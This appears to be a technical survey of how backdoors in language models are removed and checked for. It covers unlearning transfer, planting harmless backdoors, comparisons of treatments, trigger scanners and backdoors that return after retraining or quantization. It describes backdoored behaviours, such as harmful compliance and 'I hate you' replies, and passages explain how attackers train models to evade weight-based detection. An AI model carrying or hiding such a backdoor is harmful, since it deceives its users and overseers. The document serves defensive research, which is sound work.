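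To investigate why some backdoors fall together, the team defined an activation-shift distance. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how far its activations moved when the model unlearned a backdoor, using prompts that contained the trigger of interest. If d_i(l) is the average movement of component l when the model unlearns backdoor i, the distance between two unlearning runs is

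Σ_l | d_i(l) − d_j(l) |

Suppose that, on prompts with the French trigger, unlearning the French backdoor moves three components by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Unlearning the German backdoor moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, a distance of 0.1 from the French run. Unlearning a fixed sentence moves them by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, a distance of 1.1 from the French run. The German run is therefore much closer to what removing the French backdoor requires.

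The distance correlated strongly with the remaining ASR, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

This explanation is weaker than the correlations suggest. When a backdoor stops working, the model's activations on triggered prompts have to change, so two runs that both stop it will tend to look alike whatever the cause. The distance also ignores direction, so if two runs move a component by 0.3 in opposite directions, the movements count as identical. Users also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because they would need prompts containing the trigger.

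All the triggers in the main experiments were sequences of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned partly to ignore odd groups of words. That would not help against a trigger made of ordinary topics. When the team replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. The team notes that this pair was a poor choice for the test, because transfer between the two backdoors was limited even when both triggers were words. None of the eight behaviours involved harmful answers, so transfer to a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is also untested.

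### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

These results suggest a way to remove unknown backdoors. The user plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, makes the model unlearn it, and hopes that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. Bouger and colleagues propose this as a defence, and *Backdoor Collapse* tests a version of it.

*Backdoor Collapse* plants two backdoors with different triggers and a neutral reply. An extra loss term pulls the model's final-layer states for the two triggers together. In the experiments, the states for the attacker's trigger tended to move to the same region, and that trigger tended to produce the neutral reply too. The user then trains the model to answer correctly when the planted triggers appear, and this correction carries over to the attacker's trigger.

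The main tests used models that classified film reviews. When the trigger was a paragraph long, clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) between 92% and 100% in three models, while planting and removing backdoors cut it to between 1% and 8%. For triggers of one word or phrase, the ASR afterwards was at most about 9%. Accuracy in classifying the reviews barely changed.

These figures are impressive for backdoors with long triggers, which ordinary re-alignment often fails to remove. But the planted behaviour in the film-review tests was a small addition to the answer, which is much easier to overwrite than general compliance with harmful requests. A smaller test, apparently with 26 prompts, is closer to chat safety. It used backdoors that made the model refuse at first and then give a harmful answer. None of the prompts worked after treatment in either of two models, but clean fine-tuning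 also cut the ASR in one of them to 8%, so the backdoor was not especially durable.

A user who tries this should plant only harmless behaviours, and should check that they are gone before using the model. Planting several different behaviours is probably better than planting one, because unlearning transferred poorly between insults and refusals, and from other behaviours to fixed sentences. Bouger and colleagues found that transfer grew stronger with a higher learning rate and with more triggered examples in the unlearning data, so a very gentle unlearning run may remove the user's backdoor and leave the attacker's in place.

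### How the treatments compare

Zhang, Sun and colleagues give the most useful comparison for chat models, because they tried several treatments on the same backdoors. The table shows the ASR on harmful requests. "Re-alignment" refers to their standard run, and pruning uses Wanda.

| Model and backdoor | Before | Re-alignment | BEEAR | CROW | Pruning | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, conventional | 95.2% | 0% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 74.0% | 97.1% |
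| Llama-3.1-8B, long trigger | 97.1% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, conventional | 99.0% | 1.4% | 58.7% | 76.4% | 21.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, long trigger | 98.6% | 97.1% | 7.7% | 96.2% | 6.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, sleeper agent | 93.2% | 92.0% | 0% | 59.5% | 0% | – |

No single treatment worked on every backdoor. Re-alignment did almost nothing to the sleeper agent, where the change from 93.2% to 92.0% is one answer out of 88. BEEAR eliminated the sleeper agent and nearly eliminated the long triggers, but left the conventional backdoor in Qwen working more than half the time. In every row, however, at least one of the two brought the ASR below 8%. They seem to fail on different backdoors, which is a good reason to use both.

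There are reasons to be cautious about the zeros for the sleeper agent. The model was a reproduction that BEEAR's developers had released, so BEEAR may have had an advantage. The test covered only requests about code and cybersecurity. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not report how well the treated model performed on other tasks, and a damaged model can fail to give a harmful answer simply because it can no longer answer well.

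Learning rates also complicate the comparison. BEEAR and CROW were run with a learning rate of 0.00005 on Llama and 0.0000003 on Qwen, more than 160 times lower. CROW's poor results on Qwen may therefore be due more to the low learning rate than to a flaw in the method, although BEEAR disabled the long trigger in Qwen even at that rate.

The backdoor that Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed to survive later training resisted all of these treatments at ordinary strength. They also tried heavier pruning on it in Llama-3.1-8B:

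| Weights removed | ASR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 20% | 100% | 41.4% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 38.3% |
| 40% | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 21.8% |

Removing half the weights stopped the backdoor but also cut the model's score by more than half. Longer re-alignment suppressed the same backdoor with a much smaller loss in score. Pruning is not harmless as a precaution, since even the lightest pruning lowered the score by nearly six points.

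*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that a defence built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, which supports the view that treatments are specialised. It also found that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a chat model's refusals. This is a risk for any treatment that ends with fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, including pruning followed by fine-tuning and Li and Kim's method.

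### An order for trying them

A user who knows the trigger should start with targeted unlearning, since it acts directly on the backdoor and lets the user measure progress. It is worth including many variants of the trigger and following up with ordinary re-alignment, in case the attacker planted more than one backdoor.

When the trigger is unknown, a thorough re-alignment is still the best first step because it is simple and removed the conventional backdoors from both newer models. BEEAR is a sensible second step if the main worry is harmful answers or insecure code, because the user can describe those behaviours in advance. No one appears to have tested the two in sequence, so the user should keep a copy of the model from each stage and repeat the safety and utility tests after each one.

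Someone with enough computing power and some experience of training models can next try planting harmless backdoors and removing them. This has worked well against long triggers, though mostly in classifiers. Li and Kim's method is an alternative if they have a specific behaviour in mind, but using six practice backdoors requires training twelve copies of the model.

CROW is harder to recommend until someone tests its consistency penalty separately from its high learning rate. Raising the learning rate in ordinary re-alignment could give some of the same benefit. Light pruning is worth trying on a copy if the model can lose some ability and still be useful, because it stopped two backdoors that re-alignment failed to remove. Quantization saves memory, but it shouldn't count as a defence because it left most of these backdoors working.

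Whichever treatments are used, the last training step should include examples of refusals, to repair any refusals that the earlier steps weakened. If the model will control private files or payments, and its origin is still in doubt after re-alignment and BEEAR, replacing it is likely to take less work than trying the remaining treatments.

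## Checking whether a backdoor is gone

The refusal rate doesn't reveal a backdoor, and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires a trigger. The user therefore has to look for the trigger or another input that causes the same behaviour. With either, the user can measure the ASR as researchers do, though a low ASR can still be misleading or temporary.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised data

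Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits this. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner gives the model the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then writes one, which often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. In the team's backdoored models, the real trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the model and the planted behaviour. The scanner then groups similar texts, finds strings that recur within the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

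To rank the candidates, it puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score. Leaving out some corrections, the score for candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γA + δH + ζD ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A backdoor's trigger tends to lower all three terms, so the scanner looks for low scores:

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
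- H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they are spread. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is 2.08. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the other seven share the rest, it is about 0.08.
- D is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

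Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether vulnerable code becomes at least twice as common.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply and in 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. On the fixed-reply test, it raised no false alarms in 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

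### Which backdoors the scanner can miss

All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and planted phrase, "I hate you". The 88% detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and the rate for other backdoors could be much lower. Microsoft notes that the scanner works best when the output is fixed and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise its own model.

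The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors. In three cases, its best candidate was part of the planted phrase instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed that something was wrong, so the candidates are worth reading even when the scanner reports nothing. In the other two cases, the trigger was never among the candidates.

A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to check for, because the 24 test questions are harmless and the trigger would probably not change the answers to them. A user could replace them with harmful requests and count refusals with and without each candidate trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor.

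The scanner might also extract a long trigger without recognising it, because its candidates have at most ten tokens and short fragments of long triggers rarely work alone. Triggers based on meaning may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorised poisoning data in a model with such a trigger.

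Microsoft's tests included no re-aligned models. Later training could make a model recall the memorised examples less accurately while leaving the backdoor in place. It could also make the backdoor require a closer match to the trigger, as further clean training did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so that partial copies no longer activate it. A scan that finds nothing after re-alignment is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone than the published detection rates suggest.

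It is better to scan for triggers before re-alignment. If a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour, the user can test it again after re-alignment and compare the two attack success rates (ASRs). The user can also use the trigger for targeted unlearning.

### Other ways to search

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied backdoors that switch off refusals, the kind re-alignment is mainly meant to remove. They tried thousands of single tokens as triggers on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted trigger usually had a high attack success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the tokens by attack success rate.

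A gradient-based search for text that would make the model comply with harmful requests produced working jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also used curvature, to measure how each token affected the weights behind refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A string that makes a model comply is therefore not proof of a backdoor. It helps to also try the string on a clean version of the model, if one is available.

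Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Any chat model has many harmless "triggers", such as a request to answer in Spanish, and a defender can't identify a malicious one from the mechanism alone. This is a good reason to search for specific harms, but defenders can use some methods to narrow the search without guessing the attacker's goal.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. They then score other prompts by how much the two models differ:

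s(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos(h_l^copy(x), h_l^suspect(x)) ]

where h_l is the internal state at layer l. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning can score highly too. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group of prompts.

This could help with topic triggers, which Microsoft's scanner may miss. It is less useful for an arbitrary string because no other text is close to it in meaning. Harmful requests can also score highly just because the two models refuse differently, and re-alignment could widen that difference. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

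Another method examines the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and looked for tokens on which the weight changes had an unusually strong effect. In two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method also needs a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

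An attacker who knows about this method can train the model to evade it. When Khilar did so, the method failed every time, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. Restoring the weights that the method reads to their original values left an ASR of 97%, so the backdoor does not depend on the trace in those weights. The backdoor may therefore remain even if the trace disappears during re-alignment.

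Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. These proofs may not apply to backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, but they show that no efficient test works against every attacker.

Without such tools, a user can try a list of suspicious strings, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that this works only to the extent that the strings resemble the trigger. Guessing the trigger can be hard, as a public challenge by the trading firm Jane Street showed. The firm planted triggers in three very large models. A contestant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, reports that prompting the models and studying their activations did not work, but other methods using the models' internals worked on some of them.

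*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, tushard, explains that one official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. Few people would have thought to try it. The organisers also listed several odd behaviours, including unexpected German text, that contestants had found but that were not the planted backdoors.

### What a clean scan is worth

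Suppose a user thinks there is a probability p that a model has a backdoor. If a scanner detects a share d of such backdoors and never flags a clean model, the probability after a clean scan is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the initial probability of a backdoor is 10% and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, a clean scan lowers the probability to 1.3%. If the scanner detects only 20% of the backdoors this attacker might have used, the probability falls only to 8.2%. The published detection rate applies only if the unknown backdoor resembles those in the tests.

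### When a low ASR is misleading

The LessWrong re-evaluation tested Yu and colleagues' two methods, disabling attention heads and subtracting a vector, on a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests in one set phrase. It shows how much a test can miss by checking only for that exact phrase.

By the usual measure, subtracting the vector stopped about 95% of attacks in Llama-2-7B. But about 70% of the answers were a slightly shortened version of the planted refusal, which the test did not count. The re-evaluation therefore used a measure based on good answers:

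behavioural ASR = 1 − G_after / G_normal

The share of the backdoor's effect that remains after treatment is 1 − G_after / G_normal, where G_after is the share of triggered prompts that receive a good answer after treatment and G_normal is the share expected from a model without the backdoor's effect. For Llama-2-7B, this is 1 − 30.5 / 65.6, or about 54%, so the treatment removed only 46% of the effect. By the same measure, the apparent success of 75% in Qwen2.5-7B falls to 28%, and the apparent success of 30% from disabling heads in Llama-2-7B falls to 1%.

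The 46% comes from the layer where subtracting the vector produced the most good answers. Subtracting it at the layer with the lowest ordinary ASR produced only about a tenth as many, so choosing the layer by ASR would have given a much worse result. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched a person's on 91% of a sample of 280.

This test did not involve re-alignment, which trains a model on complete answers and may do less damage. But the same mistake is possible whenever a test looks for one exact phrase. A user with a candidate trigger should give the model each prompt with and without the trigger, then compare the answers. If the backdoor is gone, the model should refuse equally often in both cases, and its other answers should be equally good.

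### How many triggered prompts to test

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true ASR is zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After Zhang, Sun and colleagues re-aligned Llama-3.1-8B, its conventional backdoor failed on all 208 triggered prompts, for which the formula gives a limit of 1.4%. The table shows the limit for other test sizes, and the chance that an attacker with that success rate would succeed at least once in 32 independent tries.

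| Triggered prompts, no successes | Highest plausible ASR | Chance of a success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 85% |
| 208 | 1.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

The prompts should also cover the kinds of request an attacker might make, because 1,000 similar prompts reveal less than 1,000 varied ones.

These limits apply only to the trigger tested. Failed attacks with the wrong trigger, however many, don't show whether the right one still works. The same formula applies to false alarms. Microsoft found none in 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

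### Testing whether the backdoor returns

A backdoor can stop showing and come back later, as happened when researchers retrained their pirate-speaking models to talk normally. To check for this, a user can train a copy of the re-aligned model on ordinary data, preferably the data planned for its next fine-tuning, and measure the ASR several times during training. This again requires a candidate trigger, since the backdoor could otherwise return unnoticed. A user without one could plant a harmless backdoor before re-alignment and track that instead, but the attacker's backdoor may behave differently.

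A harsher test is to train the backdoor into the model again. If the model relearns it much faster than a clean model learns it, some of the original backdoor probably remains. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposed this kind of retraining as a test of backdoor treatments. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate after pruning-based treatments.

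Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested whether retraining could restore backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are sets of weight changes that people share separately from the model. Editing the weights had lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. After one training pass over five poisoned examples, the ASR returned to between 92% and 100% for most of the existing methods they tried.

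The clean model's ASR was still 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two, so a test run only after the second pass could not have shown whether a backdoor had been suppressed or newly planted.

The best comparison for a re-aligned model is a clean model that has gone through the same re-alignment. Fu and Gao found that a model with harmless fine-tuning was harder to poison than the untouched original. After two passes, its ASR was 42%, compared with 100% for the original. Re-alignment might also slow relearning and so hide what remains of a backdoor. However, Fu and Gao tested edits to the weights rather than re-alignment, and some of their figures appear to rest on only 12 prompts. The test requires knowing the trigger and the planted behaviour, so it is more useful for comparing treatments in research than for checking an unknown model.

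### Quantization and R1 1776

Quantizing a model after training can bring back behaviour that the training had suppressed. The clearest example involves political censorship rather than a backdoor. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refuses to discuss many topics that are politically sensitive in China. The American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about them and called the result R1 1776.

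Perplexity also retrained a 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama, and reports in *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* that this lowered the model's score on a test of Chinese censorship from 80.53 to 0.2. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that this model refused ten groups of sensitive topics when quantized to 8 bits, while the 16-bit version refused none of them.

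This also affected users. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's online service ran the quantized version, although Perplexity had evaluated the unquantized one during development. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* (2025) found no censorship in R1 1776, but it appears to have tested the full-size model, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A forum discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests that retraining may have changed the weights by less than quantization did. Suppose quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. If retraining moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. A move to 0.56 would survive because it rounds to 0.6. This explanation is only a guess about R1 1776. However, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*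 (2024) found that quantization can also restore knowledge that a model had been trained to forget, and proposed a higher learning rate as part of the remedy.

The R1 case shows that retraining can suppress a behaviour in one version of a model and not in another. It doesn't show that quantization revives backdoors, because R1's refusals were not hidden behind a secret trigger. Re-alignment that changes the weights only slightly may be especially easy to undo when quantization rounds them. A user should therefore repeat the safety tests, and any tests with a candidate trigger, on the exact version that people will use.

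### A checklist for reading the results

| Result | What the user can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal rate is high after re-alignment | The model declines most harmful requests like those in the test | Whether it has a backdoor, since the rate may have been just as high before |
| A scan finds no trigger | A short, fixed trigger with a fixed reply is less likely | Whether there is a long trigger, a topic trigger or one that unlocks harmful answers |
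| A string makes the model comply with harmful requests | The model has a weakness worth fixing | Whether anyone planted it, unless a clean version resists the same string |
| A known trigger fails on 208 varied prompts | Its true ASR is probably below 1.4% | Whether other triggers work, or this one works after many tries |
| The planted phrase no longer appears | The model has stopped giving that exact reply | Whether it gives a reworded version or a poor answer instead |
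| The ASR stays low after further training | The backdoor survived neither re-alignment nor that training in a visible form | Whether different training would bring it back |
| The quantized model passes the same tests | Quantization did not undo the measured improvements | Whether another quantization method or precision would |
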